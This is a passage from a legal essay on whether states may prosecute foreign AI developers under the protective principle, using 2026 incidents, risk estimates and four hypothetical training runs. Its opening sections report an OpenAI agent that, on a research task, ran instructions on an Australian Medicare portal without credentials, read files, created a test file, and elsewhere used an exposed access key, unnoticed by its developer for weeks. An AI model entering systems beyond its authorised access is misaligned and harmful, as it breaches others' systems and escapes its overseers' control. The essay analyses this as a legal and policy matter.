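
The incident closest to a claim under the protective principle happened in June 2026, when an agent from an American company entered an Australian government website. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

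Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It then read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file.

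OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's security staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later.

The damage was small. Medicare handles the health data of more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026), but the hacked portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Human hackers have done far more damage, including the 2022 theft of personal and health claims data on about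 9.7 million customers of Medibank, a private insurer, which is listed in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The Medicare case is therefore weak evidence that AI threatens a state's survival. It is better evidence that a developer can lose control of an agent and not notice for weeks, and that the affected government may not notice either.

Australia did not need the protective principle, so this is not a precedent for it. The agent's instructions ran on a government server and left a file there. Assuming the server was in Australia, those effects gave Australia ordinary territorial jurisdiction. OpenAI could have argued that the effects were too slight to count as "substantial", but breaking into a government's computer is normally a crime whatever the intruder finds there.

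### What Australia did in response

By early December 2026, Australia had apparently charged no one and had not changed its law. In September the government set up a taskforce that, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, would consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

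HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), an Arabic account that draws on the Associated Press, says this is unclear. Arab 48's more cautious account seems right, since no court considered the question. Intent is one likely difficulty, because hacking offences usually require a person who means to gain access, and OpenAI said that it did not intend this.

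Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wanted to close that gap. He said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. They ask the government to consider:

- mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time
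- legal protection for developers and others who disclose incidents
- criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation
- a "failure to prevent" offence, for a company whose model does harm after the company fails to take reasonable steps to stop it

The Australian government also plans to create a regulator that could fine developers and have independent evaluators test their models. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

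The "failure to prevent" offence would make prosecution easier by requiring proof of carelessness instead of intent. But it would apply only after a model had done harm, so it would not cover a dangerous training run before then. The planned safety duties would apply earlier, since companies would have to maintain security at every stage of development. However, iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes a statement in which ministers said these duties would bind companies "that wish to operate in Australia". Australia would be regulating access to its market, which is a much safer basis for jurisdiction than the protective principle. The isolated developer in the earlier example does no business in the claimant state, so such a law would not apply to it.

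Australia's restraint is limited evidence against the need to criminalize foreign training, though a host state could point out that Australia saw no such need even after an agent had entered its government's systems. The intrusion was minor, and the company responsible wanted to keep doing business in Australia. The government might act differently if it faced a grave danger from a company with no such interest.

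### What nobody can measure in advance

No frontier training run has caused a catastrophe, as the developer's lawyers would stress, but this record cannot rule out a small risk. Suppose there had been 100 comparable runs, each with the same independent chance of disaster. If that chance were 10 percent, the probability of no disaster in all 100 would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. At 1 percent, it would be about 37 percent, and at 0.1 percent, about 90 percent. A clean record would therefore practically rule out a 10 percent risk, but it could not settle whether the risk was 1 percent, 0.1 percent or zero.

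A frontier run is also not very comparable with earlier ones, because its purpose is to produce a more capable model. The claimant state could fairly say that past safety is a poor guide, but its own evidence of incidents with earlier models does not show how a new one will behave either.

Before a run starts, experts can estimate its size and extrapolate from older models. During the run, the developer can test intermediate versions, but it may still not know until late how capable the model is. In August 2026 OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it did not decide that the model had reached that level until September, two days before it began releasing it. If the developer was unsure at that stage, a foreign government with no access to the model would have trouble knowing at the start of a run whether the model would reach that level.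 Tests also measure what a model can do in an artificial setting. To estimate the chance of mass death from the results, someone has to estimate how the model would behave in the world and how well defences would hold.

Experts disagree about much of this. One worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better systems that speed it up further. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers about the pace of AI. On some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A claimant state could use this to argue that, if progress can suddenly accelerate, waiting for clear proof of danger may mean waiting too long. But the extrapolations are tentative, and automating research is still several steps away from causing deaths.

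Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive vary widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, using a different definition, expected the first general AI system in 2032. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, does not think today's language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence.

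These forecasts are about when certain abilities will arrive. A court would want to know how likely a particular run is to kill people, and an expert who expects general AI in 2032 may still think the run starting next month is harmless. Judges often decide cases where experts disagree, but when the evidence is evenly balanced, they rule against the side that has to prove the danger.

### One state's expected loss

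A claimant state might try to get around this uncertainty by calculating its expected loss. Suppose it has 50 million people and a catastrophe would kill 1 percent of them, or 500,000. Its expected loss is 500,000 deaths multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe. The last column of the table assumes that a successful prosecution would remove only a fifth of the danger, because other developers might soon train a similar model. All the figures are hypothetical.

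| Chance that the run causes the catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected deaths avoided by prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 100 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Even the smallest expected loss is serious. Governments spend a great deal to prevent 500 deaths, and a company that knowingly imposed such a risk at home could expect to be regulated. The expected loss is 100 times larger at a probability of 10 percent than at 0.1 percent, and nobody can currently say which of the three disputed probabilities is closest to the truth for a given run. The calculation also omits the run's benefits, such as medical research that might save lives in the claimant state.

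However, jurisdiction does not depend on the number of expected deaths. A state may prosecute someone for forging a single banknote, even though the forgery costs it almost nothing. A foreign cigarette factory may contribute to thousands of deaths among a state's people, but nobody thinks the state can therefore prosecute the factory's managers under the protective principle. The forger has attacked something that belongs to the state, while the cigarette company has harmed private people through trade. A very large number of expected deaths might make an AI developer's conduct worse than either, but it cannot show that the developer's managers aimed at anyone, because the number is the same whether they hate the claimant state or have never thought about it.

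Expected loss does not show a special connection to the claimant state either. If the catastrophe killed 1 percent of people everywhere, more than 80 million would die, and the claimant state's 500,000 deaths would be about 0.6 percent of the total. If expected loss alone created jurisdiction, China and India would have the strongest claims over nearly every dangerous activity because so many people live there.

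Mass death also does not necessarily endanger the state itself. Peru recorded COVID-19 deaths equal to about two-thirds of 1 percent of its population, one of the highest rates in the world, and its government continued to function. A claimant state could reply that protecting its people's lives is a government's most basic function, and most courts would probably sympathise. Its case would be stronger with evidence that the model could disable the government, for example by breaking into the networks that run defence, payments or elections.

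The calculation still helps in judging how grave the danger is and whether a prosecution would be proportionate, but the claimant state needs facts about the developer to show aim or connection. It might prove that the company trained the model to attack that state's networks, or that its agents had entered the state's systems before and its managers kept the same weak controls. After the Medicare incident, for example, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that its agents might break into Australian government websites, though a developer with no such history could.

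### The proof a court would want

What prosecutors must prove depends on how the legislature defines the crime. If the statute bans any unlicensed run above 10^27 operations, they only have to prove the size of the run and the lack of a licence. The legislature would have assumed the danger, much as Congress did in the drug cases, and a foreign government would have little reason to accept that assumption. If the statute bans *dangerous* training, prosecutors must also prove the danger, normally beyond reasonable doubt. They would not have to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not. With a sound basis for the estimate, a court can be sure that someone created a 1 percent risk, just as it can be sure that a drunk driver endangered people he did not hit.

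The table lists the main facts a court would probably want, whichever kind of statute it applied. No court has tried such a case, so the list is inferred from the tests discussed earlier.

| What the claimant state should prove | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The run exists and is at the frontier | Computing logs, chip purchases, electricity use | Developer, suppliers, host state |
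| The model has or will probably gain dangerous abilities | Tests of intermediate versions and earlier models | Developer, outside evaluators |
| The developer may lose control of it | Records of past incidents, security audits, design of the test environment | Developer, sometimes its victims |
| The managers knew of the danger | Internal warnings, risk assessments, messages | Developer, present and former staff |
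| The harm would reach the claimant state's essential interests | Studies of weaknesses in its own networks and services | Claimant state |
| Stopping this run would reduce the danger | Progress of other developers | Other developers, intelligence agencies |
| The host state will not deal with the danger | Diplomatic exchanges, the host's own safety reviews | Both governments |

The developer holds most of the evidence, and the claimant state has no right to search the developer's offices abroad. Satellite images and import records might reveal a large data centre, but not whether anyone had tested the model properly. Intelligence agencies may know more, but a government that relies on secret sources must either expose them or ask a court to trust it.

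The 2026 incidents show how much outsiders depend on the company's own disclosures. When Hugging Face reported its intrusion to the police, it did not know whose agent was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Australian officials knew nothing about the Medicare intrusion for 84 days. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company's notice arrived.

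Early official accounts can also be wrong. In September Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration information and survey statistics.

The evidence that the claimant state does have may hurt its case. The Medicare portal ran on an old system, and the Australian government's Protective Security Policy Framework *Policy Advisory* warns that frontier AI worsens the risks from legacy systems and known weaknesses. A developer's lawyers would ask why the state had not fixed its own computers before trying to prosecute foreigners. Burke gave a partial answer when he said that the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is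 right, even a diligent government may not be able to fix everything in time, but it would still have to show that it had tried.

Threatening to prosecute foreign developers for dangerous training could also make it harder for a state to get evidence about the runs that worry it most. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The Australian review recommended exploring legal protection for people who disclose such incidents, presumably because companies say less when what they disclose could be used to convict them.

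## Applying the tests to four training runs

The result of a prosecution would depend on who is training the model, under what local law, and what has already gone wrong. The isolated developer from the earlier example is useful again here. It plans a six-month run of 10^27 operations in the host state, and its managers are foreigners to the claimant state. The facts can vary in four ways:

- The lawful run: the host state permits the run, experts disagree about the danger, and the developer has no tie to the claimant state.
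- The relocated run: many states, including the host, have made runs above a certain size a crime. The developer leaves a country that enforces the limit and moves to the host, which does not.
- The run after an intrusion: during training, the developer's agents enter the claimant's government computers. The managers find out and carry on with the same weak controls.
- The military run: the host state's armed forces train the model themselves.

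No court has decided a case like any of these, so the verdicts below are inferences from the tests and precedents. They depend heavily on a few legal questions that the precedents leave open.

### Does "directed against" cover recklessness?

Roughly, people are reckless when they knowingly take a serious risk without a good reason. Managers who thought their model might kill many people, and carried on for profit, would be reckless even if they hoped it would not. The claimant state would have to argue that such conduct is "directed against" it.

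Both sides could cite section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*. One clause covers foreign conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect, and another covers conduct "directed against the security of the state". The claimant's lawyers could argue that the drafters wrote "intended" when they meant it, so "directed against" must describe where the danger falls, not what the defendant wanted. The host state could reply that directing an act against something is necessarily deliberate. It could also point to the newer list in H2O's *Restatement (4th) § 412 Jurisdiction Based on the Protective Principle*, since forgers, spies and people who lie to consuls all know which state they are dealing with.

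Older national codes also seem to differ on whether a crime against the state's security must involve an attack. The French code that Harvard Research quotes punished crimes "attentatoire" to the safety of the state, a word that suggests an attack. Colombia's code of 1890 covered acts and omissions that "compromise" the country's security, and a reckless training run could do that without being an attack. But Colombia's code was unusually broad, so it is poor evidence of what states generally accept.

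Undersea cables are a helpful comparison because a careless ship can damage them as much as a hostile one. *Conventional Jurisdictional Approaches to Protecting Submarine Cables and Pipelines* concludes that coastal states can rely on the protective principle and the effects doctrine to punish "deliberate damage" to cables connected to their territory. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea also covers damage through culpable negligence, but leaves punishment to the ship's flag state or the culprit's own state.

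Finland tested some of these limits after the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across a power cable to Estonia and several telecommunications cables in December 2024. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, but in October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because it treated the damage as an incident of navigation. Prosecutors appealed, and the ruling was about the law of the sea, so the comparison is loose. But the case shows that a state can suffer damage to important infrastructure and still have trouble prosecuting the foreigners who caused it.

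Resar's test is easier for the claimant to meet. Her second link requires that the person can "actually harm", or seeks to harm, the state's essential interests. Read literally, that covers someone who could do great harm without wanting to.

Recklessness can probably be enough if the person knows that the danger falls on a particular state. Suppose an engineer opens a dam's gates to save his own reservoir, knowing that the water will flood the capital of the country downstream. He bears that country no ill will, but few people would say that his act had nothing to do with it. Managers who know only that their model might endanger humanity have not singled out any state, even in this weaker sense.

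### A danger that falls on every state

If a shared danger were enough for jurisdiction, all 193 members of the United Nations could prosecute the same managers, and they could set different limits. A developer facing bans at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations could be safe from prosecution everywhere only by obeying the 10^25 limit. The most cautious government would in effect set the limit for every data centre, including those in countries that had considered that limit and rejected it.

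Resar writes that if conduct in State A is threatening but does not target State B, State A is arguably the one suited to prosecute. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar position on computer networks. Its group of Chinese and European lawyers accept that cyber activities could engage the "vital interests" behind the protective principle, but they say a state also needs a "linking point" with the foreign conduct. They worry that online, almost everything can be said to affect almost everything else. Their agreement carries some weight because Chinese and European governments disagree about much else.

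The claimant state can reasonably reply that a danger does not become smaller because other people share it. Ten families living below a badly built dam each have a complaint. International law recognises something similar. Under Article 42 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a breach of some obligations injures every other party because it undermines the whole bargain. If one party to a disarmament treaty, the usual example, secretly rearms, each of the others may complain, even though none has suffered more than the rest.

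But that rule depends on an obligation that states have already accepted, and it allows claims against states, not company managers. It supports the idea that a shared danger can matter legally once states have agreed on a limit, but it does not help a government that has set the limit on its own.

A government could instead say that it is acting for everyone. Criddle's *Extraterritoriality's Empire* cites Ryngaert for the view that states can use their jurisdiction to promote cosmopolitan norms, and Dodge for the view that unilateral laws help bring about negotiations in the long run. These are serious arguments, but they justify acting in the common interest rather than protecting one state in particular. A state that relies on them should expect other states to question its authority to act on their behalf.

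A danger that threatens every state equally does not create a special connection with any of them, so a state claiming jurisdiction needs some further fact, such as an earlier intrusion into its networks.

### Is there a liberty to train a model?

The Harvard draft's exception for guaranteed liberties does not apply merely because there is no local ban on training. According to the comment by Harvard Research, the guarantee has to come from an organic law (such as a constitution), legislation in force or an authoritative judicial opinion. The scholars thought that a state that has given such a guarantee should answer for the consequences itself, and that punishing the individual who relied on it would "victimize" that person.

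In most countries, no legislation guarantees a developer's liberty to train models. Montana comes closest. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the state government to restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A developer with a data centre in Montana could argue, with some justification, that legislation in force guarantees its liberty to train.

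That argument has several problems. The Act protects computing for *lawful* purposes, so it does not clearly protect a use that another valid law forbids. It also allows restrictions for compelling reasons, and preventing mass death would surely be one. Congress could override it with a federal limit on training. The Act still grants a liberty despite these limits, but a court would have to decide whether that liberty covers a run with a serious chance of catastrophe, and could reasonably decide that it does not.

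The second possible guarantee is freedom of speech. American appeals courts have treated computer code as expression in several cases. In *Bernstein* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the rehearing never produced a ruling on the question. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

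*Corley* is the most useful of these cases for analyzing a training run. Publishing a training algorithm communicates something to other researchers, but running it on 160,000 chips for six months communicates very little, and nobody can read the resulting weights as an argument. A developer could argue that it trains models to produce speech, as a newspaper buys a printing press, and that a ban on presses would be a ban on newspapers. This analogy has some force against a law that targets models for the political views in their output, but much less against a limit based on the size of a run or a model's ability to attack power stations.

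A licence is a harder case. If the host state's regulator may grant or refuse permission as it likes, the licence probably only lifts a prohibition. If any developer who passes certain safety tests is legally entitled to a licence, the licence looks more like a guarantee. It also gives foreign courts a better reason to decline jurisdiction, because the host state has at least examined the danger.

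### What AI laws prohibit today

No law in force in late 2026 appears to make it a crime for foreigners to train a model above a given size abroad. The laws that set computing thresholds use them to trigger regulatory duties.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose these risks. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the European market. The penalties are fines.

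California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold for its safety duties. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, which is the language of the effects doctrine.

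American export controls come closer to treating a model as a threat to security. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the first controls on exporting advanced model weights, which the Biden administration introduced and the government rescinded in May 2025. Those controls restricted where weights could go, but they did not forbid a foreigner from training a similar model in their own country without American technology.

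The thresholds are also badly suited to defining a crime. At the speed assumed earlier, the developer's six-month run would pass the European threshold on its second day and the Californian one in its third week. A criminal ban at either threshold would make the managers liable long before anyone could test the finished model. Such an early trigger is reasonable for a duty to notify a regulator but harsh for a prison sentence, especially if the defendant, unlike a developer under the EU AI Act, cannot rebut the presumption of danger.

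A claimant state could fairly say that these laws show a common belief that very large runs deserve special attention. But the same legislatures responded to the danger with testing and disclosure rules, which suggests that they consider large runs acceptable under certain conditions. This is nearly the opposite of the state practice the claimant needs under Resar's test.

Van Benthem and colleagues point out that the ordinary rules on jurisdiction apply to new technology automatically, so nobody has to find practice specific to computer networks before using them. The same must be true of AI, so a government does not need an AI precedent to invoke the protective principle. It still needs to show that a training run falls within the principle as it stands, which is harder because no similar offence exists elsewhere.

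### The lawful run

The claim against the lawful run should fail. The Harvard draft comes closest to allowing it, because the draft exempts only acts done under a liberty guaranteed by the host state's law, and the host has probably not guaranteed a liberty to train. But Article 7 covers only crimes "against" the security of the state claiming jurisdiction, and it is doubtful that a run that endangers everyone equally qualifies.

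Article 12 of the draft would cause a further problem because it forbids a state to prosecute a foreigner who is not yet in its custody. Some countries held such trials in 1935, and the Harvard scholars thought they were too likely to be arbitrary, particularly since evidence and witnesses would be abroad. The claimant state could perhaps still issue a warrant during the run, but it could not try the managers until it had them in custody. By then the run would usually be over, which would remove the main reason for using the protective principle before any harm occurred.

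Necessity would be even harder for the claimant to establish. Disputed forecasts support only an apprehension of danger, which was not enough for Hungary. The claimant may also have contributed to the situation. If its own companies are racing to build larger models, the foreign developer can argue that it is doing the same partly because they are.

Neither of Resar's links is present. States do not criminalize the conduct, the close analogies all involve someone who chose a target, and the developer has no relationship with the state claiming jurisdiction.

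Better evidence would change some of this analysis. Suppose the host state's own scientists concluded that the run had a 10 percent chance of causing mass death, and its government let the run continue anyway. It would be very hard to deny that the claimant had a legitimate interest. Even then, necessity would be the more honest argument, because the claimant would be admitting that it was doing something it normally may not do. Stretching the protective principle to cover the case would give every other government the same power over far less dangerous runs.

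### The relocated run

Once the host has banned runs of this size, the developer loses most of its best arguments. It cannot claim a guaranteed liberty to commit a local crime. The managers can hardly raise Colangelo's objection about unexpected laws, since they moved to avoid the limit. A foreign prosecution also does not impose an alien policy on the host's people.

Article 8 of the Harvard draft, on counterfeiting, omits the exception for guaranteed liberties because states already punished counterfeiting at home and cooperated by treaty to suppress it. States could eventually treat training above an agreed limit the same way. The claimant would then have a stronger case for jurisdiction, and it would matter much less whether the managers had aimed at anyone.

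The draft also provides a fallback in Article 10, which covers crimes that do not threaten the state's security. If the act is also a crime where it took place, another state may prosecute a foreigner for it, but must first offer to surrender the accused to the local authorities. It may prosecute only if they do not accept, and the penalty may not exceed the local one. These conditions would suit the relocated run well, because they give the host the first chance to enforce its own ban and prevent the claimant from imposing a life sentence for an offence that is minor under local law. But Article 10 was only a proposal, and many states would not accept such wide jurisdiction today.

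Which state is prosecuting makes a large difference. The country that the developer left can often rely on territory, if the managers planned the move or began the run there, or on the managers' nationality. It might also adapt an argument from Nagel (2023) about sanctions against Russia. In *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions*, she finds that these sanctions go beyond the traditional grounds of territory, nationality and security, and proposes preventing evasion as a justification for giving them some reach abroad. A rule against evasion would fit a company that moved its chips across a border to escape a ban, but not one that had always been abroad and had never been subject to the ban.

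A third state that has never had any tie to the developer has a weaker claim. It satisfies Resar's first link if enough countries apply the ban to foreigners abroad, but it would have difficulty satisfying the second. It would also have to meet the necessity conditions by showing that nothing less than prosecution would work. The obvious alternative is to ask the host to enforce its own law, so the claim would be premature until the host had refused or plainly done nothing.

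A treaty could solve most of this, and the 1929 counterfeiting convention already has a suitable mechanism. Under Article 9, countries that generally accept jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad should punish a foreign counterfeiter found on their territory as if he had committed the offence there. This duty applies only if another country has requested extradition and they cannot grant it for a reason unrelated to the offence. If an AI treaty had a similar clause and the host country were a party, the claim against the relocated run should succeed. Without such a clause, the country that the developer left has a good claim on other grounds, and a third state has an arguable one.

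### The run after an intrusion

The claimant can prosecute the intrusion on territorial grounds, as Australia could have done after the Medicare incident. The protective principle matters for a different charge, that the managers continued training after learning what their agents had done.

This charge has the specific connection that the lawful run lacks. The managers know that their own agents have entered this government's systems and could do so again, so they have more than a general warning about humanity. This is the kind of recklessness that "directed against" can most plausibly include. The effects of the intrusion supply Resar's second link. For the first, the claimant can draw an analogy with hacking, which nearly every legal system punishes.

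It is less clear how serious the intrusion has to be. States disagree about this even when another state is responsible. Kurosaki explains that France and the 55-member African Union treat any unauthorised state access to a country's networks as a violation of its sovereignty. Most Western states see a violation only if there is physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with an inherently governmental function. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that can be violated.

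These positions concern states, not companies, but they roughly indicate when an intrusion touches an essential interest. An agent that reads aggregate health statistics would meet only the French and African standard, while one that stops a tax office from collecting taxes would also meet the Western one. A government would look inconsistent if it called an intrusion by a company's agent an attack on its vital interests while its own intelligence services secretly entered foreign networks in a similar way and its lawyers said that this broke no rule.

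The necessity conditions suggest a narrower remedy than banning the run. After a minor intrusion, the developer could cut the training environment off from the internet, restrict the agents' tools, or pause until outsiders had checked its controls. If any of these would prevent another intrusion, prosecuting the developer for training as such would go too far, and the offence should instead be to continue the run without adequate controls.

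On that narrower charge, the claim is the strongest of the four under the protective principle itself. It would probably succeed if the intrusion reached an important function of government and the managers then ignored a clear warning. It is doubtful for an intrusion as small as the one in Australia. The claim depends surprisingly little on catastrophic risk. If the claimant wins, it will be because of an intrusion that has already happened on its own computers, and a conviction would not establish that any state may prosecute a developer merely for building a very dangerous model.

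### The military run

A state may have more reason to fear a foreign army's AI model than the model in any of the other cases, because the army may intend to use it against that state. The developer of a commercial chatbot has no such intention. In that sense, the army's training run is more clearly "directed against" the state claiming jurisdiction.

The claim still fails. Article 14 of the Harvard draft, on acts that the local law *required*, would usually protect soldiers who train a model under orders. Article 11 also preserves the immunities that international law gives to foreign states, which would protect many of the officials involved. The scholars' reason for protecting guaranteed liberties applies even more strongly here, because a host state that orders a run should answer for it.

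A private contractor could rely on Article 14 if the host compelled it to help under a national security law. If it instead chose to bid for a profitable contract, the exception would not protect its managers, because the company was not required to do the work.

Necessity fails because it bars acts that seriously impair another state's essential interests, a condition that hardly mattered for the commercial runs. Defence is among a state's most essential interests, and criminalizing its main weapons programme would seriously impair it. Resar's first link also fails, because states do not treat each other's weapons development as a crime.

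Kurosaki traces US indictments of state-linked hackers back to 2014, when the United States charged members of China's People's Liberation Army. Prosecutors accused those officers of breaking into the computers of American companies. They did not charge anyone with developing the tools in China, which would have been a closer comparison to a training run.

Nuclear testing is a better guide to how states handle this kind of dispute. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand objected that France's atmospheric tests in the Pacific were spreading radioactive fallout over their territory. They had evidence of physical effects as well as a fear of future harm. They took France to the International Court of Justice rather than rely on criminal charges against the French scientists and officers. The Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, because France announced that it would stop testing in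 the atmosphere. A state threatened by a military training run would also be wise to treat it as a dispute between governments.

The table sets out the results for all four runs.

| Run | Harvard draft | Necessity conditions | Resar's two links | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Doubtful: no guaranteed liberty, but no crime clearly "against" the claimant | Fails: peril not established | Fails both | Claim fails |
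| Relocated | Probably allowed, and Article 10 offers a fallback | Fails until the host refuses to act, then depends on the evidence | First link likely, second weak unless the developer left the claimant state | Succeeds under a suitable treaty, otherwise arguable |
| After an intrusion | Probably allowed if the intrusion threatens security | Arguable for a grave intrusion if nothing milder would work | Both arguable, through analogy and effects | Plausible for continuing without controls, not for training as such |
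| Military | Barred for acts required by local law, and by immunity | Fails: impairs the host's defence | First link fails, second depends on the target | Claim fails |

### How drafting could change the verdicts

The wording of the offence can make some of these claims much stronger or weaker. The worst version would punish anyone who "trains an artificial intelligence system in a manner harmful to national security". Its wording would cover all four runs and a good deal of ordinary research, and would give foreign judges no way to tell a dangerous run from one the legislating state merely disliked.

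A narrower offence would be defined by a specific danger, such as a model that can disable government networks without human help, and would use the size of the run only to decide which developers have to be tested. The prosecution would then have to prove the danger. This would rarely save a claim to jurisdiction over the lawful run, because a better definition does not connect the run to the state claiming jurisdiction. It would help a great deal after an intrusion, when the offence could be continuing a run without specified controls once the developer's agents had entered a government system.

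The statute should also require proof that managers knew facts showing the danger, for example from their own safety tests or from evaluators whom both governments trust. A warning letter from the claimant should not be enough, because it proves only that the managers know of an accusation, and a hostile government could send one to every competitor of its own companies. A claim would then cover managers who ignored their staff's findings, but not those who sincerely and reasonably disagreed with a foreign ministry.

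The statute should also require prosecutors to notify the host state before charging anyone. Resar quotes the legal scholar Iain Cameron, who argues that there may be a general duty to notify and consult affected states in advance. The host would receive whatever evidence the claimant could safely share and a fixed period to inspect or stop the run. This matters most for the relocated run, where the host already has a law it could enforce. The host could still refuse, but its refusal would show that the claimant had first sought its cooperation.

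A 90-day notice period would use up half of a six-month run, and a developer that expected charges might hurry or hide its work. A shorter period for emergencies seems reasonable if the claimant has to explain the urgency. The Harvard draft's ban on trying the same person again for the same acts is also worth copying. If the host has genuinely prosecuted the managers, the claimant should accept the result.

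Applying the same rule at home is probably the easiest way for the claimant to strengthen its case. Doing so weakens the argument that the claimant helped to create the danger, and it requires no sacrifice from a claimant that really believes such runs are intolerable. It would not be enough on its own, because a state with no AI industry could ban all large runs at home, lose nothing, and still have no connection with a data centre on another continent.

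The most powerful change would be a multilateral trigger, under which the offence would not apply to foreigners until other states had endorsed the limit. The trigger might be 60 countries adopting the same ban, or an international body finding that a class of runs was dangerous. Either condition would bring a run of the first kind closer to the second, because the managers would be breaking a widely shared rule rather than defying one government's opinion. It would also end the problem of conflicting thresholds.

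Much depends on whether the trigger needs the host's agreement. If it does, the claim is well founded, but a government that wants to attract dangerous runs can withhold its agreement. If it does not, 60 countries could set the rule for a host that has rejected it. They would have a far better case than one country acting alone, especially if the host had refused to let anyone inspect the run. But they would still be asking the host's courts and police to respect a law that the host's own legislature had rejected.

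## Enforcing the claim against people abroad

Even if a court accepted a claim against a relocated run, or against managers who ignored an intrusion, the run would continue while the claimant state's officials tried to take a defendant into custody.

### What officials may not do in the host state

The *Lotus* rule against exercising power on another state's territory covers arrests and other forms of enforcement. Ryngaert's examples include seizing evidence and inspecting facilities. The claimant state therefore could not send officers to detain the managers, remove the chips or check the safety controls without the host state's consent, however serious the offence. In an international armed conflict, the parties may detain or kill each other's combatants, but that power comes from the law of war, not criminal jurisdiction.

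Officials might try to interrupt the run from their own offices by hacking the data centre. Ryngaert finds little official practice of police breaking into foreign computers even to collect evidence, and concludes that such hacking probably breaks the same rule. Halting a run would interfere with the host far more than copying a file. He thinks officers may perhaps be allowed to log in to a foreign network with credentials they obtained lawfully, because they would then arguably be acting at home. That argument would be hard to extend from reading a log to deleting a model.

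A production order, which compels a company to hand over data it controls, is a more promising way to get evidence. Western governments increasingly issue such orders to internet companies that do business on their territory but store the data abroad. Ryngaert considers it unsettled whether international law permits this. If a developer rented its computers from a cloud company with offices in the claimant state, prosecutors might get the computing logs by serving an order on that company. They would have nobody to serve in the case of the isolated developer.

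### Indictment, warrant and arrest

Prosecutors can usually obtain an indictment and a warrant while the defendant is abroad, but they have to decide whether to keep the charges secret. Managers who don't know about the charges may travel and be easy to arrest. Publishing the charges gives them a reason to stay at home, but it may frighten investors and staff while the run is still going. A government that mainly wants to stop the run should publish the charges, and one that mainly wants a trial should wait. Notifying the host state in advance, as the statute proposed earlier would require, makes secrecy much harder.

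If a manager lands in the claimant state, the police can arrest him without anyone else's consent. An arrest in a third country is more likely, since a manager who fears prosecution will avoid the claimant state first. The claimant could ask Interpol, the international police organisation, for a red notice, which is a request to police in other countries to find and provisionally arrest a person. Each country decides how to respond. Interpol's constitution also bars it from political or military matters, so it would probably refuse a request about a military run and might refuse one based on national security.

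### Meng Wanzhou and the length of a training run

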